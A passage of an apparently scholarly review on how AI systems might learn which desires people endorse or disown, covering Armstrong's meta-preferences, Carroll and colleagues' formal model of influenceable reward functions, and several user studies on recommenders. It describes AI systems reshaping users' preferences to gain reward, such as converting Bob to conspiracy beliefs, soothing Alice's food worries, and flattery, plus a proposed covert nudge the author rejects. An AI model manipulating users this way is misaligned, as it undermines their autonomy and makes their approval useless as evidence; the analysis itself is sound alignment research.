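Steiner worried that reflection might end far from where it started. He considered averaging over the many ways someone might change herself, so that one chance event would not determine the outcome, but he doubted this would work because small changes can have disproportionate effects. A participant at his talk said that trying to become more agreeable, or less so, can change a person's values in surprising ways, and that people sometimes notice in time to correct course. A simulated person could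 also notice and correct course, but only if the simulation included her capacity to be alarmed by what she was becoming.

### Arguments she has not heard

The two approaches are hardest to tell apart when a person's present wishes refer to future arguments. Armstrong thinks meta-preferences are generally conditional, and *Conditional meta-preferences* gives several examples. Someone may want to adopt a philosophical position if she hears a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. Someone else may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence, but give it up if most of his friends do.

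How well a system can handle such a wish depends on the condition. If the woman is happy to enjoy gossip as long as it hurts nobody, the system can look for signs that it has hurt somebody. If she would give up gossip when her friends did, the answer depends on her friends, and a social media company might be influencing all of them at once. If she would give it up on hearing a convincing argument, the system has to predict which arguments she will hear and who will make them, because a skilled speaker might convince her either way.

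Armstrong would allow a conditional wish only if a short stream of information could meet its condition without much risk of manipulation. He would also give such wishes more weight when they fit a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be. A wish such as "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it" would otherwise let the system escape its restriction to short questions. He suggests that this wish might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories could sound convincing, but that works only if the system considers all of them rather than presenting one and leaving out the rest.

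The restriction has a drawback, however. The man brought up to be ashamed of his attraction to men might sincerely want to change his mind if he were wrong, but perhaps no short stream of information would persuade him.

### When the system causes the verdict

A short conversation may not be safe either. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that most people accept a pleasant ten-minute talk with someone they disagree with but object to brainwashing, and he asks what to think if the two are the same thing. No human can brainwash most other people in a ten-minute talk, but a sufficiently capable AI system might. How much protection short questions offer therefore depends on how persuasive the questioner is and what it gains from the answers.

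A system that chooses the questions and then earns reward for satisfying the answers has an incentive to ask questions whose answers are easy to satisfy. If it has plenty of gossip to offer, it will do better by describing gossip to the woman as a way of staying close to friends, because she will then endorse her taste for it, as the system predicted.

The problem gets worse as the system looks further ahead. *Models of preferences in distant situations* compares two ways of judging what a person would want in circumstances far from her present ones. The system could use the preferences she would have by then, but it might have shaped those preferences itself. It could instead apply her present meta-preferences, but they might be wrong for that situation, and she could come to resent her past self, whose wishes still constrained her.

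Armstrong once suggested that some manipulation might be desirable. People tend to reject values that someone else imposes on them, so they would probably object if a machine announced what they really preferred. He wrote that if the designers were confident that the machine's account was safe, they might want the machine to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A reader replied that people should be free to object and change the account, and that they would trust the system less if they found out about the nudging. The reader's position seems better, because once a system can cause a person to agree, her agreement is no longer evidence that its account of her preferences is accurate.

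### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of this danger. The usual model of an AI system's decisions has states of the world, actions, and one fixed reward function. They add the person's "cognitive state" *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. At step *t*, the world is in state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the person is in state *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the system takes action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>. Together these determine how likely each next state is:

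P(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, so a person can score the same event differently after their cognitive state changes. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

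In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now gives each showing a score of −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives it 100. If the system shows him this content three times, the total depends on whose scores it adds up:

| Whose scores count | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
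| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he is at each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

By the earlier Bob's standards, the system has done something terrible three times, but by the later Bob's it has served him perfectly. A compromise that adds up his reactions as they happen still favours converting him, because the later scores make up for the first.

The scores alone don't justify siding with the earlier Bob, though many readers will want to. Suppose the system were instead giving piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them. The scores could be exactly the same, yet many people would side with the later child. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our judgement of the influence without changing the mathematics.

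In another of their examples, which is close to the woman's case, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. A shopping service could similarly persuade the woman to stop minding her sweet tooth, and a prediction that she would come to endorse the craving would then be correct.

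Such influence can arise even when no designer wants to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible reward functions and cannot go back once she changes. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of her reactions as they happen. If it can earn a higher average reward after changing her than it ever could without changing her, its best plan over a long enough period is to change her. For example, if changing her loses 100 units of reward but raises the daily reward from 5 to 6, the system recovers the loss after 100 days.

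Making the system plan over shorter periods would remove this incentive but could create others. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets an immediate response and damages the user's trust only later. Planning further ahead would lead the system to account for that damage and avoid it.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise. They find that each one either favours undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

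| Notion | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her evaluation at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her evaluation at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Her evaluation at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Evaluations she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her preferences improve beyond that, and can still influence her |
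| Constrained real-time reward | Her evaluation at each moment, provided the system leaves the development of her preferences unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her immediate evaluation of the next step only | Makes the system less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change her |
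| ParetoUD | Only conduct that every reward function she could have rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows nothing else |

Carroll and colleagues classify *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* under privileged reward because it treats an idealised set of preferences as the correct one. Armstrong's method, which uses a person's preferences at or around one moment, is closest to initial reward if the system keeps using the result. Developers usually train chatbots by having people compare finished answers and teaching the system to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles final reward, and it can encourage flattery because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to win them over.

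A system that uses a person's initial reward can still have a reason to influence them, even though it gains nothing by changing how they score things later. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet, and living as one makes him hate it. His later self gives each further step a score of −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

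The last notion, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It requires every version of the person that could result to judge the system's conduct at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one for which no other policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. Bob's two selves disagree so completely that only doing nothing passes. A service that reminded the woman to take her shopping bags would probably pass, but one that reduced her sweets might not, because she could become someone who objected.

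The examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. In them, the system already knows exactly what the person prefers and how each action would change her, so better predictions would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

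They also acknowledge that their model can express a person's wishes about being influenced, but only indirectly. Alice might accept a friend's argument that she worries too much about food but object to an assistant that soothed her to improve its own score. The model records how she evaluates events before and after the change, but it cannot directly record what she thinks of the change itself. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes.

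### Asking how she wants to change

Franklin and colleagues had already argued that systems should learn people's preferences about changes to their own preferences. They draw on an account in which a preference change is wrong if the person cannot detect it, because it interferes with her autonomy and she cannot understand why she wants what she wants. This rules out manipulation and induced addiction but permits learning and deliberate efforts to change one's character. So the woman could welcome a change in her liking for gossip and still reject the way a system brought it about.

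*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies this to recommender systems. Some earlier proposals penalise a recommender for causing unnatural changes in taste. One defines natural changes as those that would occur if the recommendations were random. Ashton and Franklin object that users welcome some of the changes that recommendations cause, and one of them gives himself as an example. He dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on the cooking that uses them. He might be grateful to a recipe service that changed his taste, but a rule against unnatural changes would penalise the service for doing so.

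As with Steiner's smokers, someone who feels bad about a preference may not want to lose it. Predicting only that gossip would be a guilty pleasure for the woman would therefore not show whether a system should help her stop enjoying it.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask her before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her what it has inferred about her. A user who has watched several 1970s musicals could then say that this was a passing interest, and the system would treat those viewings as an anomaly.

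Asking permission raises the problem of phrasing again. The service that wanted the woman to stop minding her sweet tooth could ask whether she would like help to feel more relaxed about food, or whether it may persuade her to give up trying to eat less sugar. Both questions describe the same change, but she might well say yes to one and no to the other.

Ashton and Franklin recognise a more serious loophole. A recommender that had to respect a user's meta-preferences could change those first, and then change her ordinary preferences with her approval. They do not know how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. This stability protects her less against a system she uses every day for years than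 against one she uses once.

### Limits on changing her

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit called reflective endorsement, which requires that a person would not be too dissatisfied when she looked back. Let *τ* be everything that happens during the period, including changes in her preferences, and let *θ*<sub>*T*</sub> be her preferences at the end of it, at time *T*. The constraint is

*J*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*) = *D*<sub>refl</sub>(*τ*; *θ*<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ *ε*<sub>refl</sub>

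*D*<sub>refl</sub> measures her dissatisfaction with what happened, as judged by her final preferences. It is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative. The tolerance *ε*<sub>refl</sub> sets how much dissatisfaction is acceptable.

The formula leaves most of the difficult decisions open. It does not specify how to find out or predict her dissatisfaction, which parts of the past count as things that could have gone differently, how large the tolerance should be, or what to do if she approves according to her values but not her immediate wants. *Constructive Alignment* says these choices carry substantial normative commitments.

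The choice of *T* matters too. The woman might be delighted a month after the shopping service talked her out of worrying about sweets, but furious five years later because she has needed several fillings. *Constructive Alignment* notes that a designer could require endorsement over a longer window instead of at one time, but somebody would still have to choose the window.

A bigger problem is that the final self does the judging, as in Carroll and colleagues' final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back with no dissatisfaction, so a system that converted him would satisfy this constraint. Another proposed limit, which forbids making someone's factual beliefs less accurate, would protect him if the conspiracies were false, but it would not stop a service from using only true statements to make the woman care less about sugar.

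*Constructive Alignment* therefore also limits how far a system may move a person. It compares her average predicted preferences under the system's policy *π* with those under a baseline policy *π*<sub>0</sub>:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>*π*</sub>[*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>*π*<sub>0</sub></sub>[*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>])

Here *d* measures distance and E is an average over the ways things might go. The sum of these gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a limit *δ*<sub>max</sub>.

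Suppose the woman's liking for gossip would stay at 50 on a scale of 100 without the system. If the system raises it to 60 in the first week and it stays there, the gap is 10 every week. After 30 weeks, the gaps add up to 300, though she changed only once. In the formula, *δ*<sub>max</sub> limits her distance from the baseline, although *Constructive Alignment* presents it as a limit on the speed of change. With *δ*<sub>max</sub> at 10, the system could move her by 10 in one week but not by 11 over a year.

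Because the formula uses averages, it also fails to protect against some kinds of influence. If a system were equally likely to push her liking to 0 or to 100, the average would stay at 50 and the formula would show no influence, even though her liking was certain to move to one extreme. Measuring the distance in each possible future before averaging would correct this.

The baseline determines how much change the limit allows. It might be what would happen with minimal intervention or, for an educational system, what a human tutor would achieve. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because she may need to change a great deal.

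The limit also treats a change the woman asked for like one she would have refused. If she wanted to learn to love opera, a music service that helped her do so could reach the limit through that change alone. A designer could exempt the changes she requests, as Ashton and Franklin's emphasis on consent would suggest, but the service would then have an incentive to get her to request them.

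## Tests with people: asking users which preferences should count

A designer can ask the woman whether she disowns her craving for sweets. Several research groups have asked real users similar questions, mostly about news and social media, and some have built systems that act on the answers.

The answers can be ambiguous. If the woman tells a researcher that she would ideally want fruit, she may be reporting a meta-preference, or she may be giving a socially desirable answer, one that makes her look good to the researcher or to herself. One way to tell is to ask whether she would want a system to act on her answer if nobody else would ever find out. If she is annoyed when the fruit arrives, she may have said it only for show. But annoyance is imperfect evidence, because an unwilling addict may also be annoyed when the drug doesn't arrive.

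### What people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for what people want to read and another for what they would ideally want to read. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, people scored out of 100 how much they actually wanted to read it, and then answered "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also scored how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal scores for ten of the articles from their "now" and "later" scores for the other 42.

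In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave only "now" and "later" scores for the 42 articles, so the system had to predict their ideals without asking about them. It then recommended one of the remaining ten articles to each person. Depending on the experimental condition, this was the article it predicted the person would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. When the researchers tested the models on the first group, a model's top-ranked article was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

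The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have chosen different articles. Apart from the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Recommended for actual wants | Recommended for ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
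| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everybody read the recommended article, even if they had chosen a random one from the ten instead, so the ratings do not come only from people who wanted to read it. Of the group offered articles that matched their predicted ideals, 60% chose the random article, yet the group felt better off after reading than the group whose articles matched their actual wants. A company that looked only at clicks would have dropped the better-rated service. The difference in what people said they would pay is less convincing, because nobody had to pay, and almost half of the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing.

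The ideal scores are weaker evidence about disowned desires than they seem to be. Khambatta and colleagues worked out what each recommender would have offered the first group. Where the two recommenders differed, the article picked for actual wants had an average actual score of 57 and an ideal score of 50, and the article picked for ideals scored 52 and 65. Picking for ideals therefore lowered the actual score by about 4 points and raised the ideal score by 15, which is a good exchange. But 50 is the middle of the scale, so on average these readers did not wish to lose their interest in the article picked for actual wants. They only wished they were more interested in the one picked for ideals. The ten articles had also produced large gaps between actual and ideal scores, so ordinary articles would probably show smaller effects.

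Asking people about their ideals invites them to present themselves in a good light. The ideal recommender was more likely to offer personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to offer a salacious paternity scandal, and few people would want to tell a researcher that they would ideally read the scandal. Choosing an article for each person, instead of giving everyone the most popular one, raised the actual score by 6.6 points but the ideal score by only 3.2. This may be because people's ideals are more alike than their wants, as they would be if many people gave the respectable answer. But people may really share ideals, or the models may just have been worse at predicting ideals.

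The ratings people gave after reading are better evidence that their ideals were sincere, because the article was still fresh in their minds. But someone who thinks sensible people read about pensions may also think he should feel better off for having read about them.

### Asking about one tweet at a time

In February 2023, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering. The users went through both sets in a random order and answered, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

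Asking users whether a preference should count is close to asking Steiner's smoker whether he would edit the machine's code, because the question is about what the system should do rather than what users think of their own wants. A man who loves quarrelling about politics might answer no because he wishes he loved it less, or because he has had enough quarrels for one week.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75. So for most content, what people engage with roughly matches what they say they want, and a designer looking for disowned desires on such a site might do best to start with politics.

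Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common in both feeds.

This suggests that many users answered honestly, since somebody who wanted to seem fair-minded would have rejected hostility in both directions, though somebody who wanted to seem loyal might not have. It also shows that people can endorse desires that others would call prejudices. The researchers tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. This greatly reduced the hostility, but it reflected the researchers' preference, not the users'. They warn that twenty tweets is a small pool, and that users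 might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring and tradition. They then had a language model label the values expressed by posts in those users' feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match between users' stated values and the posts of accounts they followed was 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that fitted users' values less well (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

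Replies may explain part of this. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the relationship between replies and values was slightly negative. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A user who values kindness and rebukes people for cruel posts may therefore get more cruel posts. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a theory that still needs a causal test, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

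Such a user might not disown any of his desires. He may be proud of his rebukes and object only to what the system infers from them. If a system asked him whether he endorsed his desire to reply, he would say yes, and the system might then show him more content to rebuke.

People may also overstate how much they value caring. Their stated values match the accounts they follow, which suggests that these values are not all for show, although this evidence is weaker because other people can see whom they follow.

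### Coins and imaginary users

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to discourage flattering answers. American participants aged 18 to 24 each spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such posts in their ideal feed. With only ten coins, they could not ask for more of everything. The participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they did not engage with these sources significantly more.

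The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues kept only people who had engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they had given at most one coin, and the final sample was 20. Giving a kind of post one coin is also weak evidence of wanting to avoid it, since an even split would give each of the eight posts 1.25 coins. And the researchers judged quality largely by a rating service's scores for news sources, so a participant might not have known that a post was low-quality.

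In interviews, the 20 participants each designed a news feed for an imaginary person, choosing among a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a young conservative. They picked and ranked posts from a set of 15 and explained their decisions, mentioning accuracy and a balance of viewpoints most often. Their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than random feeds did. But four participants produced something like an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company wants people to stay on its website. The other two wanted an educational feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

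The imaginary person was there partly to reduce socially desirable answers, since participants did not have to defend their own habits. This is a sensible precaution, but it changes the question, because someone who designs a balanced feed for a stranger is saying what the stranger should see and may not want to see it himself. Similarly, the woman could sincerely leave sweets out of an imaginary child's lunchbox without having any opinion of her own craving. A participant who explains his choices to an interviewer for an hour can also still choose answers that make him look thoughtful.

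### Which of two values is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a larger project that also asked people to judge imaginary lives. In it, 500 Americans helped build a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and one about the weapons used by the rioters of January 6. A GPT-4 interviewer then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, the interviewer might ask about a time when she had lived by the value behind it, and what she had paid attention to then. The interviewer used her answers to write a "values card", a short list of things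 to attend to when making such a choice, which she could edit until she was satisfied. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

A person considers value A "wiser" than value B in some situation if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. A may clarify what was important about B, or balance that with other things that matter. For example, a man who gives dinner parties might at first choose desserts that will impress his guests, and later choose ones that will keep them talking at the table. He realises that he wanted to impress them only so that they would enjoy the evening, so he no longer needs to.

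GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top as the researchers counted more judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

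Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. After seeing one value that others considered wiser than their own and one that others considered less wise, 89% thought their value had a fair place on the graph.

These judgements resemble meta-preferences, since they concern which ways of choosing to keep and which to give up. They are closer to Watson's account than to Frankfurt's, because they are about how to act and only indirectly about desires. But the interviewer keeps only considerations that a person wants to honour for their own sake. The woman's craving for sweets would therefore never appear on a card, and the graph could not record that she disowns it. At most, it could record the value that makes her disown the craving, and whether other people think that value is wise.

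Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their cards are harder to fake than slogans, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what to attend to. This is plausible, and people who began with slogans felt at least as well represented in the end as others did. Yet the sample cards they use to show what honesty can mean have flattering titles, such as "Epistemic Humility" and "Honest Exchange", and few people would reject such a description of themselves from a chatbot.

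The stories could sway even a participant who had no wish to look good, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say it needs more study. One check would be to have GPT-4 also write the reverse story, in which the person moves from the "wiser" value back to the other, and count how many participants accept both.

The 2024 trial produced a graph but did not train a model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord raised $5,550 towards the next step, fine-tuning an open-source model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the approach from AI systems to institutions, and presents structured descriptions of values as a common language for both.

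Klingefjord and his co-authors contrasted their graph with constitutions, which were then fairly short lists of principles for a model to follow. They complained that the principles were vague and that it was unclear which one applied when. Anthropic has since published a more detailed constitution for its model Claude, which explains the reasons behind it and directly shapes the model's training. This may partly answer the complaint about vagueness. But one document for all users cannot record which desires a particular user disowns, so the model would still have to learn that from the user.

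### Letting people edit what a model has inferred

Even people who are trying to be honest may not be able to say what they want. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people know the result of an intuitive decision, such as that the nachos look better than the salad, but often not how they reached it. Correcting a description may be easier than writing one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system on this idea. It works as follows for films:

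1. A language model looks at many pairs of films and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses these reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action, and describes both ends of each.
3. It compares films on each dimension, and the comparisons give every film a score.
4. A second model has already turned each film's description into a list of 4,096 numbers. A statistical fit finds the combination of those numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension.
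5. A user makes 20 choices between two films. After each choice, the system shows her three statements about what it would infer, for instance that she loves action.
6. She affirms or removes each statement. In another version, she can move it to a different level on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".
7. The system fits a weight for each dimension to her choices and her edits.

If *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is how much more of dimension *k* the first film has than the second, and *θ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the user's weight for that dimension, the model's probability that she picks the first film is

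P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Σ*θ*<sub>*k*</sub>*u*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>)

Her edits give each dimension a target, *θ̄*<sub>*k*</sub>, which is the average of the levels in the statements about it, with each removed statement counting as zero. If the system infers a liking for action four times, each time at a level of 0.8, and she affirms all four, the target is 0.8. If she removes three, it is 0.2. The system then rescales the targets and chooses the weights that minimise

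−Σ log P(her choice) + (*λ*/2) Σ *θ*<sub>*k*</sub>² + (*μ*/2) Σ (*θ*<sub>*k*</sub> − *θ̄*<sub>*k*</sub>)²

The first term is large when the weights predict her choices badly. The second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards her edits, and *μ* sets how strongly.

The researchers tested the system on films with 449 people and on moral dilemmas with 450. They asked the second group which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. For both groups, they measured how well the system predicted each choice from the person's other choices. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

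| Version | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, no edits | Random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm or remove | Named dimensions, no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level | Named dimensions, no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions helped most. Edits also helped, especially after only a few choices, but affirming and removing statements about films made no reliable difference. The people who edited these statements still preferred the profile based on their edits to the one based on choices alone, and rated its predictions as more accurate.

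### What removing a statement means

Suppose a man chooses an action film and removes the statement that he loves action. He may mean that the statement is false, because he chose the film for its lead actor, or that it is true but he does not want it to count, because he thinks he watches too many action films. Wojtowicz and colleagues intend the edits as corrections, which fits the first meaning, but the formula treats both the same way.

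If the statement is false, the system should stop predicting that he will choose action films. If it is true and he disowns the desire, the system should still predict that he will choose them and change only what it recommends. Armstrong's method had the same difficulty, because one weight had to represent both how tempting sweets are and how much the temptation should count.

Because the researchers measured success by how well the system predicted choices, the second kind of edit can only look like a mistake. They also chose the value of *μ* that predicted choices best, which was usually between 0.01 and 1. Suppose the man makes 20 choices between an action film and a quieter one, where the two always differ by 1 on the action dimension, and he picks the action film 15 times. His choices alone give action a weight of about 1.10. If he removes every statement that he loves action, the target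 becomes zero, but with *μ* at 1 the weight falls only to 0.88. The system then predicts a 71% chance that he will pick the action film, down from 75%. That is a reasonable forecast, but it would probably not satisfy a man who had asked 15 times for the desire not to count.

Disowned desires might also explain why removing statements helped with dilemmas but not with films. The film question asked what people would rather watch right now, so temptation could affect their answers, whereas a judgement about ethics is already a considered one. If some people removed true statements about films because they disliked how the statements described them, the system would have predicted their choices less well. But changing the levels did improve the predictions for films, which counts against this explanation because the same motive should have affected those edits.

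The profiles that people preferred even though they were no more accurate are just as hard to interpret. People may have liked these profiles because they described the kind of viewer each person wanted to be, because they were flattering, or because people like a profile they helped to write. The comparison is also imperfect because participants saw profiles made with the original settings, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers chose afterwards.

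Two buttons would separate the meanings of "remove". The first would let the man say that a statement was wrong, and the system would correct its forecast. The second would let him say that the statement was right but should not count, and the system would still expect him to choose action films but stop recommending them for that reason. To test the second button, researchers would have to withhold some of his verdicts from the system, rather than some of his choices, and see whether it could predict those verdicts.

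## Whether the method would match human verdicts on evolved tastes

A system would match a person's verdicts on her evolved tastes if it correctly predicted which ones she would keep or discard, without having been given her views on them. The calculation with sweets and music does not meet this standard, because the woman had already stated both verdicts. To meet it, a system might learn her verdicts on a few dozen other likings and then correctly predict that she would gladly lose her enjoyment of gossip but would miss her fondness for bonfires.

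The method would also have to account for differences between people. If one woman wanted to lose her taste for gossip and her sister wanted to keep hers, a system that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about one of them.

### Why evolutionary origin is a poor guide

Asking whether a taste evolved does not separate sweets from music. A more careful rule would discard only tastes that no longer do what they evolved to do. This works for the sweet tooth, since sugar is no longer scarce. But contraception has separated most sex from having children, and few people want to lose their sexual desire for that reason. The rule also cannot be applied to music if music is a by-product that never had a function. And it would keep a man's jealousy if it still drove off rivals, even if he hated being jealous.

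Armstrong's example of fear shows that people can give different verdicts on the same evolved response. They instinctively fear touching a fire and do not want to lose that fear. Someone afraid of flying may wish he weren't. Roller coasters, like planes, are extremely safe, and nobody wants to be crippled by fear on one, but a ride that felt perfectly safe would be dull, so people want to feel some fear.

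Suppose a man's fear of heights is 6 out of 10 on both an aeroplane and a roller coaster, but he would like it to be 0 on the aeroplane and 4 on the roller coaster. A system that stored a single verdict on this fear might average the two targets and aim for 2, leaving him nervous on the flight and bored on the ride. The system needs a verdict for each situation, and sometimes the verdict has to specify how much of the feeling he wants. Someone may likewise want no craving for sweets in the supermarket and a little at a wedding.

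### What people feel torn about

There is little direct evidence about which desires people disown, but psychologists have measured how often desires conflict with people's goals. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 205 adults from in and around Würzburg, Germany, carried a BlackBerry for a week. The device signalled seven times a day, at a random moment in each two-hour block. Each time, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They also rated from 0 to 4 how much it conflicted with their personal goals.

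Participants reported 7,827 desires. Of these, 53% involved no conflict, 27% conflicted mildly or somewhat with a goal, and 20% conflicted quite a lot or highly. The strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with a goal, so a system could not use strength to predict which desires were troublesome.

Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, divide the same data by kind of desire. Desires for leisure and sleep conflicted most with other goals. Desires for spending, sport, media use and tobacco also conflicted more than average, and desires for non-alcoholic drinks conflicted least. This is more evidence against sorting desires by origin. Sleep and thirst are both ancient bodily needs, yet they are at opposite ends of the list, while tobacco, which our distant ancestors never smoked, conflicted more than average,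 as sleep did.

But a desire can conflict with a goal without being disowned. A student who longs to sleep through a lecture probably doesn't wish he never felt tired, and the same desire will cause no trouble on Sunday. Of the goals that participants said their desires got in the way of, 57% concerned achievement or the use of time, partly because almost three-quarters of the participants were university students. Only about 4% of the goals were to end a dependence or remain abstinent, which come closest to wanting to be rid of a desire.

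People can also disown a desire that doesn't get in the way of anything. A man who enjoys hearing about his friends' failures may wish he didn't. Because the enjoyment doesn't take up his time or money or harm his health, he might truthfully report no conflict.

Resisting a desire is not much better as evidence that a person disowns it. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires, and they were more likely to resist a desire the more it conflicted with a goal. A student who pinches himself to stay awake is resisting the desire to sleep, but a system that concluded he disowned that desire would harm him.

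Onlookers' ratings may be a poor guide to people's verdicts on their own desires. Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 people outside the main study to rate how problematic each kind of desire would be for an average person. By these ratings, women in the main study had less problematic desires than men, but they reported slightly more conflict (1.15 against 1.08). People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict, although the outsiders rated their desires as slightly more problematic, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Perfectionists reported more conflict. A system that relied on the outsiders' ratings would tend to underestimate conflict in perfectionists and overestimate it in entitled people.

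### Whose values decide what someone really wants

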